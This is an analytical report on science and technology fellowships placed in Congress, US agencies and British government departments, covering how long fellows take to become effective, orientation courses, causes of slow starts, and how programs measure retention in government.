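Several scientists from AAAS-affiliated programs would partly agree. Colin McCormick joined a House office in 2003, straight from a doctorate in optics, and worked on nuclear proliferation and troop deployments. He said in Physics Today's *Physics Fellows Bring Science to Policymaking* (2004) that his specific expertise "didn't really come into play", but that the ability to work independently and judge what mattered did help. In *From Lab to Legislation*, McCormick adds that legislators valued fellows mainly for being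 able to talk to both scientists and politicians. None of the topics Keating-Bitonti worked on came from her dissertation, either.

Ana Aviles, a statistician at the federal standards laboratory NIST, spent ten months as a House member's main adviser on science and technology. In *My experience as a Commerce Science and Technology Fellow on Capitol Hill*, Aviles writes that her subjects included biorefineries, marine sanctuaries and the switch to digital television, and that she learned to "adapt in a second and communicate in a minute".

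Committee work can be a closer match for a technologist's training. Sandia National Laboratories' *Working at Congress* recounts the experience of Matthew Allen, a nuclear scientist who served on the House Homeland Security Committee in the 2007–08 Congress. Physics Today noted that a physics fellow on the House science committee in 2004 could expect to spend more time on science than she would have in a member's office.

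The activist's argument has two weaknesses. First, this fellow had both technical training and policy experience, so it is unclear which of the two produced their success. Second, another of Shorr's fellows gave a reason to value specific knowledge. He had disagreed with two other fellows about an issue he knew well, and became warier of his own opinions on subjects he knew less well. His experience suggests that knowing the subject is worth a good deal more than offices may think, relative to a general ability to "speak tech".

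Much of the disagreement goes away if the two sides are thinking of different tasks. A fellow needs technical knowledge to find the flaw in a company's claim, and political judgment to decide what to do about it. One supervisor told Shorr that fellows often lack a "political filter", meaning that they see how a policy could be better but do not ask whether the change would get any attention, or whether people back home would read about it in the local paper.

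The fellow with the least knowledge of policymaking had to learn what the job was. At first, the fellow thought that the staff had grand ideas but no ability to carry them out, and did not see why their conversations were worth having. Later, the fellow understood the conversations as a way to collect competing views before advising someone with the power to decide. The fellow said this change took a while but gave no date for it.

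A software engineer's account of a fellowship with the Senate's investigations subcommittee, published by the engineering society IEEE-USA, shows how technical skill can combine with knowledge of an investigation. The subcommittee asked the engineer to find the 500 or fewer documents that mattered among hundreds of thousands. After learning the facts, the law and what the senior investigators were looking for, the engineer saw that many documents were duplicates. Over about two weeks of nights and weekends, the engineer wrote scripts that computed a short code, called a hash, for every file. Identical files have identical hashes, so the duplicates were easy to set aside. The engineer also wrote a manual so that law clerks could run the process.

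The engineer estimated that the tools saved years of staff time over 15 months, even though software took up only about 10 percent of the job and legal and investigative work took 80 percent. Some clerks thought the technique was a job for the IT department. The engineer had also just qualified as a lawyer, which is rare among technologists. The coding took two weeks because the engineer already had the skill, but the engineer could not have known what to build without first learning how investigators work.

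### Fellows compared with other newcomers

Shorr asked the supervisors to compare TechCongress's fellows with those of other programs. One said that AAAS fellows had trouble working outside their research specialty and knew less about the basics of government. Another rated TechCongress fellows as equal to others, and better than some health policy fellows sponsored by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, who tended "to want to watch". Shorr wondered whether technologists might be more alert than research scientists to the social and economic effects of a policy.

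Each of these is a single remark made to an evaluator working with TechCongress. Other accounts cast doubt on the one about AAAS fellows, at least as a general rule. *Physics Today* reported in 2004 that one of a new biomedical engineering graduate's first tasks in a House office was to work on a tax loophole for buyers of large vehicles. *Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* (*Physics Today*, 2006) describes a string theorist who covered arms control and a biologist who worked on energy after studying how puffins fly. The offices had these people work outside their specialties, though neither article reports how well they did. If the supervisor was right about some AAAS fellows, age may be part of the reason, since many of the physics fellows had just finished their doctorates, while TechCongress has largely recruited people in mid-career.

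Nobody compared fellows with ordinary new staff, which would be the most important comparison. Usually, a legislative correspondent answers constituents' letters and later becomes a legislative assistant who covers issues. Fellows skip the correspondent job. They can expect a legislative assistant to mentor them, says Bianco in *2012–2013 GSA-USGS Congressional Science Fellow Final Report*, and many cover issues of their own within weeks. Becoming a legislative assistant normally takes several years of low pay, according to an IEEE-USA article encouraging engineers to apply.

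Technologists seem to do in two months what takes others years, partly because there are so few posts for others to move into. A correspondent might well manage a small portfolio after two months if offered one. A fellow paid by an outside organization costs the office little, which makes it easier to hand over an issue early.

Fellows also have little competition on technical subjects. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress*, Travis Moore (2021) estimated that fewer than twenty of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology. Moore, who founded TechCongress after working as a House legislative director, also reported that 865 technologists had applied to its programs over the previous year. Because selection was so competitive, we can't tell from the interviews how soon an ordinary engineer would earn the same trust.

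No later evaluation of congressional fellows seems to have filled the gap. AAAS asks supervisors to complete a survey at the end of every fellowship year, but it does not appear to have published the results for Congress. TechCongress's more recent writing is mostly about recruitment. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, Khan (2026), who manages the program, argues that many fellows arrive without any government experience and that this often helps them because they bring unusual ways of solving problems. Khan describes the program's aim as "essentially, a master's in Congress" and offers no ratings from host offices to support the claim about inexperience. TechCongress usually measures success by how many fellows move into permanent congressional jobs, and it counts 35 of more than 130.

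### What orientation can teach

Almost every congressional fellowship begins with a course on how Congress works. TechCongress' *Orientation*, written after its first attempt at such a course, notes that some last three days and others three months. The Government Affairs Institute's *Fellowship Program Resources* describes a five-day course from October 2024, with sessions on committees, floor procedure and the defense bill. AAAS gave its fellows nine days in 2006, and GSA's *Congressional Science Fellowship* now puts that course at two weeks. The American Political Science Association's course takes five weeks, according to the calendar of the Health and Aging Policy Fellows. The RWJF health fellows have the longest course, which lasted three and a half months for the 2025–26 class, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Placements of the 2025–2026 RWJF Health Policy Fellows Announced*.

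TechCongress trained its first class of fellows for two weeks in January 2016 and recorded what worked. Sessions on technology policy were mostly unsuccessful. Fellows got the most from learning how Congress works, and their best day was the one they spent there, watching two hearings and a committee markup and talking to the staff who had managed the markup. Reading the full rules of the House and Senate on the fourth day was unproductive, because the rules meant little to people who had never seen them in use. Reading the 2001 authorization for the use of military force worked better, because it is only 60 words long and fellows could examine every word and see how much depended on it.

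By 2026 the course had grown to three weeks, and TechCongress had built it around the documents staff produce. Fellows study committee jurisdictions in the first week. In the second, they write memos, learn the purposes of different kinds of letters, and plan a hearing. They spend the final days preparing for interviews with offices. Most of these skills are institution-specific, and the theory predicts that a sponsor will pay to teach such skills.

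Nobody has tested whether a longer course shortens ramp-up time. A supervisor told Shorr that anything a fellow could learn beforehand or in the first month would "dramatically" improve the year. But the fellow who took his own meetings attributed 95 percent of his learning to showing up and watching the office work. The only criticism of fellows as passive was about those from RWJF, the program with the longest orientation. This suggests that months of preparation do not guarantee a quick start, but it is not evidence that long courses make people passive, because RWJF recruits health professionals, many of them established academics.

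Even fellows who have taken the course can feel lost. David Cook, an army veteran, was 35 when he began looking for an office. He had "no idea" what he was doing, he recalls in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*. He expected to report to a 26-year-old just out of law school.

The main drawback of a long orientation is the time it takes. An orientation of three and a half months would use up more than a quarter of a one-year fellowship before the fellow reached a host office. The Horizon Fellowship avoids some of this delay by training people before they start. From January to March, its 2026 fellows took a part-time remote course, designed to fit around their jobs, on how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spent a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field before they began to look for a host.

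## Interviews and supervisors' ratings in government departments

Fellows in Congress often earned their first responsibility within about two months, but those in ministries and agencies tend to describe a slower start, even where their hosts were delighted with them by the end. The fullest accounts come from a British scheme that placed academics in government departments and from the AAAS fellowships at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American foreign-aid agency.

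### Academics in British departments

The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), which funds British social science, launched its Policy Fellowships in June 2021. The scheme placed 24 academics from 20 universities with ten hosts, a mix of central departments and devolved governments. *Stepping Out* (Flinders and Benson-Egglenton, 2024) is an evaluation of the scheme written for UKRI, the council's parent body. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton interviewed 18 of the fellows and 11 host staff in February and March 2024. They judged the scheme very successful, and none of the 24 fellows dropped out.

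These fellows were social and data researchers, not engineers. An engineer would probably have had the same trouble with passes, managers and unwritten rules, and might have found it harder to deal with. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton were surprised by how many fellows had already worked with policymakers. This experience often eased the move.

A fellowship lasted up to 18 months, much of it part-time. The fellow first spent one day a week for up to three months preparing for the placement while still working at the university. The placement lasted six to twelve months, at three to five days a week, and was followed by up to three months of part-time work on sharing the results. Three months of preparation at one day a week is only about 13 working days, so calendar time makes these fellows look slower to become effective than they were.

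Flinders and Benson-Egglenton asked what had helped or hindered fellows' work, and many of the answers described a slow start. They did not ask how long fellows took to become useful, and they give no figure. Some fellows faced a "steep learning curve", and some said they never fully understood how their department worked. One took a long time to work out who was who and was still not sure of having done so by the end. The same fellow called the research the easy part because it was familiar, though it took time. Finding out what the department already knew was harder, since people kept moving between teams and few could say where anything was. These accounts roughly match what the theory of general and institution-specific skills predicts.

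The fellow with the slowest start had come to do data science. They met many people in the early weeks but did no practical data work for a few months. Their manager had changed the week before the preparation phase began, and little happened in the first month. The fellow said that managers changed twice in the first few months, and that the third was junior, new to the team and less sure of its priorities. Nobody had defined a project in advance, and the team was too busy to think of one. Later, the fellow sometimes went weeks or months without really talking to the team.

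A host described a similar experience from the department's perspective. The official who wrote the specification for a fellowship left, the second manager went on long-term leave, and the third had played no part in designing the work and did not really understand why the fellow was there. The host admitted that the department had not made the most of that placement.

Security rules also slowed clearances, data sharing, work with outside researchers and entry to buildings. Contracts took time as well, because few hosts had taken in an academic this way before. One host had to send the agreements to both contract and employment lawyers. Some fellows lost access to government systems overnight when their placements ended, with work unfinished. One host was still arranging a data-sharing agreement because a fellow had left before finishing the analysis. A fellow who finished in August said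 the following winter that their reports were still awaiting approval.

Other fellows were useful in ways that required little knowledge of the department. Several hosts ran "advice surgeries", drop-in sessions where officials could ask a fellow about research design or existing evidence. One fellow used about 40 slides to teach a team of three or four people how to design a survey sample. Another, who worked on transport, said the work had helped distribute £400 million of public money for cutting emissions. One host thought that by the end some policy colleagues would not have known that the fellow wasn't regular staff, which is the closest anyone came to describing a fellow as fully effective. None of these accounts is dated, so they don't show how quickly the fellows became useful.

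Flinders and Benson-Egglenton also suggest that many fellows avoided culture shock because they joined teams of government analysts, who often had academic backgrounds. That fits Gathmann and Schönberg's work on moves between jobs with similar tasks. Because some of these fellows were still doing research after they joined government, their experience is a poor guide to how quickly a researcher could learn to advise a minister.

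### AAAS fellows at USAID

The American evidence covers people closer to technologists. USAID's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* counts 133 AAAS fellows at the agency from September 2018 to January 2022. Its tables include only those on one contractor's payroll, and the 109 entries count a fellow who stayed for two years twice. Almost all had doctorates, in subjects from entomology to particle physics. About 61 percent came from universities and only 6 percent from private industry, so they were mainly research scientists and seldom company engineers.

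AAAS and the contractor tracked each fellow through a fixed series of reports. First-year fellows filed one at the start of the year and another after orientation. Every fellow wrote a plan for the year and reported again in mid-March and mid-August. An AAAS program manager also held a site visit of about an hour once a year, speaking first to the mentor alone, then to the mentor and fellow together, then to the fellow alone. At the end of the year, host offices could fill in an optional survey.

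The site visit form asked mentors how far they agreed that the fellow was fully integrated into the office and that the fellow's scientific and policy input were each evident in its work. Each mentor answered only once a year, on widely varying dates. Answers from the third, sixth and ninth months would have shown AAAS roughly how long fellows took to settle in. In 2018–19, 20 of the 26 visits took place on or after 20 March, more than six months into the fellowship year. One fellow complained that the visit "came way too late" and should happen in November, when the program could still fix a bad placement. By 2020–21 AAAS was holding all 38 visits between late October and the end of February. USAID summarized the feedback as quite positive but did not publish the mentors' scores.

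The program published no before-and-after scores for skills, although fellows assessed themselves after orientation and reported twice more during the year. The closest substitutes are the year-end ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fourteen host offices and 23 fellows replied in 2019–20, and 28 offices and 38 fellows replied in 2020–21.

| Year-end question | Who answered | 2019–20 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
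| The fellow's work had a meaningful impact on the office | Hosts | 4.93 | 4.79 |
| My work had a meaningful impact on the office | Fellows | 4.52 | 4.25 |
| The fellow's general scientific and technical skills added value | Hosts | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| The fellow's specific disciplinary knowledge added value | Hosts | 4.29 | 4.46 |
| The fellow had the knowledge and abilities the tasks required | Hosts | 4.50 | 4.71 |
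| The fellow did valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done | Hosts | 4.93 | 4.82 |
| Overall performance | Hosts | 4.71 | 4.93 |
| My assignments helped me understand policymaking | Fellows | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| I am satisfied with the fellowship overall | Fellows | 4.39 | 3.80 |

In both years, hosts valued general scientific skill more than knowledge of a particular discipline, which agrees with what McCormick and other congressional fellows reported. The difference is a third to half of a point, based on a few dozen replies at most, so it is only suggestive.

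The high score for work that nobody would otherwise have done is harder to interpret. Fellows may have filled a real gap, or offices may have given them projects that could wait, which save colleagues little time. Net contribution depends on the time colleagues save, and the survey did not cover that.

In both years, hosts rated the fellows' impact higher than the fellows did. One reason may be that hosts compare having a fellow with having none, while fellows remember their false starts. Another may be that the survey was optional, and offices with an unhappy placement had little reason to fill it in. There were 14 replies in 2019–20, from a program that listed 27 fellows, and only one office replied in 2018–19. Scores this close to the maximum also cannot distinguish a good fellow from an outstanding one.

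The hosts' ratings did not match the fellows' own experience either. Fellows were much less satisfied in 2020–21, and in their comments they blamed remote work, canceled travel and a disruptive change of employer. Hosts gave their highest performance rating that same year, even though USAID noted in its lessons learned that remote work made it harder for fellows to connect with their host offices.

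The fellows' written comments give more detail about the early months than the scores do. One had joined a team that was supposed to analyze projects for USAID's overseas missions, but the team had no way to receive requests until about a month before the fellow filled in the year-end report. Another's intended project fell through, and the supervisor struggled to find a new one. A third wrote after two years that they still did not know policy or the federal government as well as they had expected. Two others left in the autumn of 2020 and filed no account of their work, so there is least information about placements that ended early.

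Some fellows also started quickly. A first-year fellow won an agency award for "swiftly acclimating and operating as a fully-contributing member" of the climate team. Another said that traveling to a mission within the first three months was invaluable for understanding what the office was for. A third said that a mentor who patiently explained the nuances of the office and the agency had made a steep learning curve much easier. As in Britain, experiences varied within the same program, and the fellows mostly attributed the difference to their supervisor or office.

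### How satisfied hosts and slow starts coexist

Part of the explanation is that hosts valued what newcomers bring from outside. The British hosts praised expert knowledge, new methods, academic contacts and a willingness to question the team's assumptions. A fellow can offer all of these before learning who signs off a submission. Independence also helped, because a fellow who did not need a long career in the department could be blunter than a permanent analyst.

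A slow start also hurts the host less than it hurts the fellow. Hosts of the first ESRC cohort were expected to pay half the cost of a fellowship, but UKRI has paid all of it since the second cohort. By Becker's reasoning, a department that pays nothing loses little when a fellow sits idle, so the change may have weakened departments' incentive to prepare for fellows. However, UKRI added an interview with the host to the selection process, which should reduce mismatches.

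Answers also depend on when the questions are asked. A mentor who gives a fellow top marks in August may have forgotten that the fellow had little to do the previous October. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton spoke to some people long after the placement. Ten of those they invited were unavailable because they had gone on long-term leave or left their posts, so the study missed some of the people who could best have described the effects of turnover.

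As in Congress, no evaluator compared fellows with ordinary recruits, and other studies of fellowships tend to focus on careers. For example, Parry (2021), in *Understanding the outcomes and impacts from PhD policy fellowship schemes*, found that fellowships for doctoral students in the UK Parliament could change the course of a career, but this gives little indication of how long the students took to learn the work.

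### Why departments look slower than Congress

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers asked their questions. In evaluating TechCongress, Shorr avoided probing for weaknesses, while the British interviewers asked directly what had got in the way. The two groups also described different levels of usefulness. The two months in Congress are the time fellows took to get their first responsibility, while a British fellow who never fully understood the department fell short of something closer to full effectiveness.

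TechCongress could also be far more selective than the ESRC scheme, which drew 96 applications for 25 advertised places. A few ESRC hosts had to accept someone without the expertise they wanted. Many of the British academics were also still doing part of their old job. A fellow working three days a week needs more than three months to work as many days as a full-time fellow does in two. One who split the week between government and university said that 80 percent plus 20 percent came to 120 or 125 percent of a full-time job, because each role had its own inbox, calendar and colleagues.

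Even so, departments do have features that slow newcomers down, most obviously security clearance, which most jobs in a legislator's office do not require. USAID fellows needed either a Secret clearance or approval for access to the agency's facilities. The last Secret clearances for fellows on the contractor's payroll arrived in the days before its contract ended on 31 January 2022, almost five months after the fellowship year began. One fellow described the wait as "a bit tough" and thought supervisors needed more guidance on what to do with a fellow in the meantime. Nobody counted the working days lost, and some fellows evidently found plenty to do without a clearance.

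Departments are also larger than legislators' offices, which have one principal and a staff small enough for a newcomer to know everyone within a week. In a department, fellows had to learn which team talks to which, in what order, and who counted as the client for a piece of work. Some upset colleagues by skipping steps that nobody had told them about.

Managers in departments also move on often. If the short tenures that Page found among British officials are still typical, a fellow has a roughly even chance of losing their first manager during a twelve-month placement. Congressional staff leave quickly too, but the member usually stays, and the member's priorities remain when the legislative director changes. In a department, a reorganization can remove the manager, the team and the reason for the project at once.

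The largest difference may be the work itself. A congressional office gives newcomers many small tasks with deadlines, and they earn a little more trust with each one that goes well. Many departmental fellows arrived to carry out a research project that nobody urgently needed, and they and their hosts often disagreed about what the job was. One fellow thought the role was to connect officials with researchers, while the department wanted a report on a topic. Many colleagues valued the result, but the fellow thought the line manager was disappointed. Another fellow's team avoided asking the fellow for help, to protect time for the project. A host said that managers did not know whether they could tell an academic what to do. Fellows in Congress learned by taking work from overloaded colleagues, and these well-meant boundaries kept departmental fellows from doing the same.

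A fellow who took part in whatever the civil servants were doing found the experience richer but fell behind on publications, which universities count when they decide promotions. Some fellows defended a slow start, including one who was glad to have spent the early phase learning which questions officials were asking before designing a project around them. This is a good reason to start slowly in research, where answering the wrong question wastes a year. It is a much weaker reason in a policy post with urgent duties, where the newcomer can learn the questions by helping to answer them.

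### Which delays a host can remove

| Cause of delay | What the host can do | How much of the delay it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| No desk, laptop or accounts | Set them up before the first day | Nearly all |
| No agreed work | Choose a first task before the fellow arrives | Most |
| Slow contracts and data agreements | Reuse the terms written for the first fellow | Most, from the second fellow on |
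| Unwritten rules about sign-off | Write them down | Some; the steps themselves remain |
| Security clearance | Apply early and prepare work that needs no clearance | Some; vetting takes the time it takes |
| A manager who leaves | Name a second contact from the start | The department cannot stop the departure but can limit the damage |
| Size of the organization | Provide an organization chart and introductions | Little |

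The estimates in the last column are judgments, since nobody has tested these remedies. Several cost almost nothing. AAAS asks mentors to arrange the computer, e-mail account, building pass and background check before the fellow arrives, and to call a month ahead about reading material and changes in the assignment. When the fellow arrives, the mentor should provide an organization chart, explain any limits on speaking for the office and schedule the first month's meetings. The USAID comments suggest some mentors did much less. One fellow never met the assigned mentor one on one, and was not sure either of them knew about the arrangement.

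Flinders and Benson-Egglenton recommend two link people for every fellow, so that the fellow still has a contact if one resigns. One British host had already done this, with two colleagues who understood the project and had time to help. A fellow at the Welsh Government belonged to two teams, a policy team and the central analysis division. De Vito, Wynne-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Policy fellowship schemes as a vehicle for co-production*, credit this arrangement with keeping the research going through staff changes and reorganizations. They also found that projects tied to the government's published program were more likely to survive such changes.

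De Vito and colleagues were the four Welsh fellows. Three belonged to the ESRC cohort, so some of them may be among the anonymous interviewees in the Sheffield evaluation, and the two accounts may overlap. The Welsh Government treated the fellows as new civil servants and gave them the usual training in data protection, security and the values of the service. The fellows thought the training was worth the time because it taught them the institution's language and introduced them to colleagues. Once they had signed up to the same code of conduct as everyone else, officials worried much less about sharing sensitive material with them.

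Experience with earlier fellows seems to help as much as any procedure. One USAID fellow reported that about a third of the office were former AAAS fellows, who knew how to fit a newcomer in. Another, whose supervisors were former fellows, said the supervisor's outlook was one of the biggest influences on whether a fellowship succeeded. By contrast, a fellow on a different team thought the team had taken on fellows mainly because hiring permanent staff was harder, and suggested mandatory training for new mentors. Several British hosts who were new to the arrangement in 2021 said they had since learned to spell out rules they had taken for granted.

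The British hosts disagreed about the preparation phase. Some wanted fellows to start full-time immediately, while others planned to make better use of the phase next time by arranging laptops and clearances. Both could be right, because one day a week is too little for a fellow to learn a department, but the weeks before a placement are a good time for the department to finish its paperwork. Starting vetting early does not shorten it but moves the wait to before the placement. The fellow then loses fewer months of the placement, but the department may wait just as long for a useful colleague.

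## Who stays in government after a fellowship

Interviews and supervisors' ratings cover the placement itself, but programs publish more about what fellows do afterwards. This is partly because the share who stay in government is easy to count and looks good in a funding application. The share also matters to the public, because a technologist may become fully effective only as a one-year fellowship ends. Published figures range from 17 to 100 percent, and much of that spread comes from what each program chooses to count.

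### One program, three rates

Since 2012, the Presidential Innovation Fellows program has placed experienced technologists in US federal agencies for one or two years at a time. The program's own article, *Presidential Innovation Fellow alumni continue their careers within the federal government* (2025), reports that over 50 percent of alumni "continue in or return to government." FedScoop gave a lower figure, more than a third, in a profile of Charles Worthington, who left consulting for the fellowship in 2013 and was still in federal service five years later. The researcher Sarah Schacht put the share at 20 percent, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*.

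All three figures can be right because they measure different things. The program's figure includes anyone who ever came back to government, FedScoop's covers those who stayed on when the fellowship ended, and Schacht looked at whether fellows were working in government two jobs later. The program had placed more than 190 people by its *PIF Impact Report 2020* (2020), and 20 percent of 190 is 38 people, while 50 percent is 95.

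Schacht applied the same test to two other programs, Code for America and FUSE Corps, and found that 76 of their 438 fellows combined (17 percent) were in government two jobs after the fellowship. The test is demanding and slightly odd. One person might reach a second job eighteen months after the fellowship and another after ten years, and someone who spends a decade in a single government post doesn't reach a second job in that time.

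### What the other programs count

TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* counts 35 full-time congressional staff among the 130 fellows the organization had placed by the end of 2025, or 27 percent. Five of the 35 came from the 2025 class, including a technical policy advisor on the Senate homeland security committee and a House Foreign Affairs Committee staffer who covers export controls. The count appears to include everyone who ever took such a job, even those who have since left, though TechCongress also describes the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers", which suggests they are current staff. The rate reasonably excludes the 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort, who have not yet finished. Including them would lower it to 24 percent.

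TechCongress also reports a much broader figure, that two-thirds of its alumni work in "public sector and social impact spaces". Its example is Victoria Houed, a software engineer who joined Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office as a fellow in 2020. She went next to Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, then ran AI policy and strategy in a Commerce Department office, and now works on letting people apply for government benefits by text message. Houed does not count as a fellow who became congressional staff, but she counts under "continue in or return to" because she went back to government at the Commerce Department, and under "social impact" whoever employs her now.

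Horizon publishes the highest rates. According to its announcement for the 2027 cohort, reposted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, over 90 percent of alumni hold full-time roles "in policy and government" after the fellowship. But Horizon places fellows in both government and think tanks, and its junior fellows can go only to think tanks, so a junior fellow who takes a permanent job at the same think tank counts toward the 90 percent without ever having worked for the government. The announcement gives no separate rate for government jobs.

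The previous year's notice, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, reports that more than 90 percent of alumni had moved to full-time policy and government roles, and that 100 percent had either done so or gone to graduate school. The number of alumni is small. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows before its 2026 class of 35, according to a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, and some of them had renewed for a second term and were not yet alumni. In a group of 50 alumni, one person's decision would change the rate by two percentage points. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors that recommends the program, also reports that every fellow who finished stayed in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge with confidence how the fellowship affected careers.

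The US Digital Corps, which took its first fellows in 2022, places early-career engineers, data scientists, designers, product managers and cybersecurity specialists in federal agencies for two years. Most of them do delivery work. For example, one member of the latest class was the only front-end engineer on the rebuild of PubMed Central, the National Institutes of Health's public archive of research papers. In *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, Kuang (2026), who directs the program, reports that 62 of the 71 people in that class (87 percent) are continuing in full-time government roles.

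The rate leaves out anyone who did not graduate. The General Services Administration (2024), the federal agency that runs the Corps, welcomed 70 new fellows in August 2024. *GSA to cut at least 100 employees, feds inside the agency say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) reported that six months later the agency dismissed many recent hires, including a significant number from its fellowship programs. The class of 71 graduates must therefore include people who started at other times, and the total omits the dismissed fellows. If there were ten of them, 62 people would be 77 percent of those who might have graduated.

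U.S. Digital Corps' *Navigating the civic tech terrain* (2024) lists 38 fellows at the start of the program's first class. The General Services Administration reported that 97 percent completed the two years and that 95 percent of the graduates planned to stay in the civil service. Those percentages match 37 graduates and 35 planning to stay, or 92 percent of the fellows who started. That rate is very high, but it is based on what fellows planned in the month they graduated. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reported in July 2026 that Digital Corps fellows typically serve about two and a half years in government. If that figure is their total service, many leave within months of graduating, after the program has counted them as staying.

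California's program has the longest record among the state fellowships. The California Council on Science and Technology modeled it on the AAAS fellowships, and 172 scientists with doctorates had gone through it by early 2025. In 2024 about 84 percent of all alumni worked in policy-related careers, 36 percent in state government and 48 percent in related roles in Sacramento, the state capital. The 36 percent is lower than the Digital Corps's 87 percent, but it covers classes going back to 2009, so some of these people had stayed for more than a decade.

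AAAS has no comparable rate. In its media material, AAAS states only that many of its fellows remain in the policy arena. Its alumni site reports three survey results: 76 percent continued to advocate for specific policy, 88 percent gained lasting professional connections, and 84 percent translate scientific content to address complex problems. These results don't measure how many fellows stayed in government, since a professor who signs an open letter about research funding could answer yes to all three. The site does not give the number of people who replied.

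The share of AAAS fellowship alumni working in government depends on whether it is calculated from people or placements. AAAS's *Stay Involved* lists 4,268 alumni and 5,605 placements, presumably because fellows who renew or change offices are counted more than once in the placements. If 1,500 alumni worked in government (a hypothetical figure), that would be 35 percent of the people or 27 percent of the placements.

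| Program | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 20%: in government two jobs later | over 50%: stayed or ever returned |
| TechCongress | 27%: became congressional staff | about 67%: public sector and "social impact" |
| California | 36%: in state government | 84%: policy-related careers |
| Horizon | over 90%: full-time policy and government roles, think tanks included | 100%: the same, plus graduate school |
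| US Digital Corps, first class | 92%: share of starters planning to stay | 95%: share of graduates planning to stay |

TechCongress's 27 percent and Horizon's 90 percent therefore can't be compared directly. Horizon's figure is more comparable to TechCongress's 67 percent, though those two are also defined differently.

### A study with a comparison group

None of these rates measures the fellowship's effect, because people who apply for such programs want to work in public service, and many would have found a way in without one. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know what similar people did without the fellowship.

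*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Sciepura, Wall and Linos, 2025) comes closest to showing who stays in government after a fellowship. It follows 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts of four American programs. The Presidential Management Fellows program placed people with graduate degrees in federal agencies. Foster America works with child-welfare agencies, and the Public Rights Project works with government lawyers. Govern for America runs a two-year program with placements in states such as Colorado and Michigan.

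The finalists reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows, because they received no offer or were never matched with a post. The researchers took everyone's job and education history from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles. The data cover ten years before each person applied and up to nine years after, or about fourteen and a half years for the average person.

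They used a method called difference-in-differences. Take 100 fellows and 100 finalists, with invented numbers chosen to match the size of the effect they found:

| People in government jobs | Before applying | Year after the fellowship | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fellows | 20 | 75 | +55 |
| 100 finalists | 15 | 40 | +25 |
| Gap | 5 | 35 | **30** |

The fellows' government employment rose by 55, while the finalists' rose by 25 without a fellowship, perhaps because people often settle into public service around that age. Subtracting the finalists' rise from the fellows' gives an estimated effect of 30. This also accounts for the fellows' head start, since they finished 35 ahead of the finalists but were already 5 ahead before they applied. Because the 17 cohorts started in different years, the researchers used a "staggered" version of the method, which broadly means estimating the effect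 separately for people who started at different times and then averaging the results.

In the first year after the program, government employment was 30 percentage points higher among fellows than the finalists' record would predict. The gap then shrank, but it was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began, six years after the end of a two-year program. The researchers found no evidence that fellows were more likely to have a job of any kind, or more or less likely to be studying, so the fellowship seems to have changed where people worked rather than whether they worked.

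According to a research brief on Linos, Sciepura and Wall's *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (2025), 57 percent of the finalists worked in government at some point in the years after the fellowship period. They were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector.

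The 57 percent and the 30 points measure different things, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. A finalist who spends two of the next eight years at a state agency counts toward the 57 percent but holds a government job in only a quarter of the yearly comparisons. Still, 57 percent of the people who narrowly missed a fellowship got into government anyway, so a program that reports 80 or 90 percent staying is counting many careers it did not cause.

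Elizabeth Linos told Harvard Kennedy School, where she teaches, that the results suggest the problem is access to government jobs, not motivation. Finalists wanted the work and had strong records, but ordinary federal hiring took 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector. She also thinks a fellowship's prestige and being part of a cohort may help people stay. Her explanation is plausible, but the study cannot separate these causes from each other, or from the advantage of already working in an agency when a job opens. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from her research group, the People Lab, leaves the causes to future work.

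### What the comparison assumes

The method works only if, without the fellowship, government employment would have risen by the same amount among fellows as among finalists. The ten years of earlier job history can show whether the two groups' careers were already diverging, but not whether people changed their minds about government work in the year they applied.

That year matters most for the Presidential Management Fellows. Finalists had 12 months to find an agency willing to appoint them, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Current student & recent graduates named as Presidential Management Fellowship finalists*. Some failed because no agency wanted them, and others presumably accepted a good offer from a consulting firm and stopped looking. Both groups were less likely to end up in government for reasons unrelated to missing the fellowship, so the true effect is probably somewhat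 smaller than 30 points.

The fellowships may also have changed the finalists' prospects. If an agency gives its one entry-level post to a fellow when it would otherwise have hired a finalist through the ordinary process, the study would record one more fellow in government and one fewer finalist, although the agency employs the same number of people. The fellowship would still have affected individual careers, but the gain to government would be smaller than it looks.

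The result may not apply to technologists, because none of the four programs is a technology fellowship, though some of their fellows surely had technical skills. Software engineers can usually earn far more outside government than social workers or policy graduates can, which could make the effect larger or smaller. Fewer technology finalists would enter government without a fellowship, so a fellowship might make a bigger difference at first. But higher pay elsewhere would also draw fellows away later, so the difference might fade in less than eight years. Almost all of the careers in the study also predate the 2025 dismissals, when people could lose their jobs because they had joined government recently.

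### What a job offer reveals about ramp-up time

Retention can be evidence about ramp-up time when a host office hires its own fellow, although staying in a job doesn't prove that someone does it well. The office has watched the fellow work for months, and to hire them it must pay the salary from its own budget, usually for the first time, and pass over other applicants. An offer therefore means that the supervisor expects the fellow to make a net contribution and to be better value than the next candidate.

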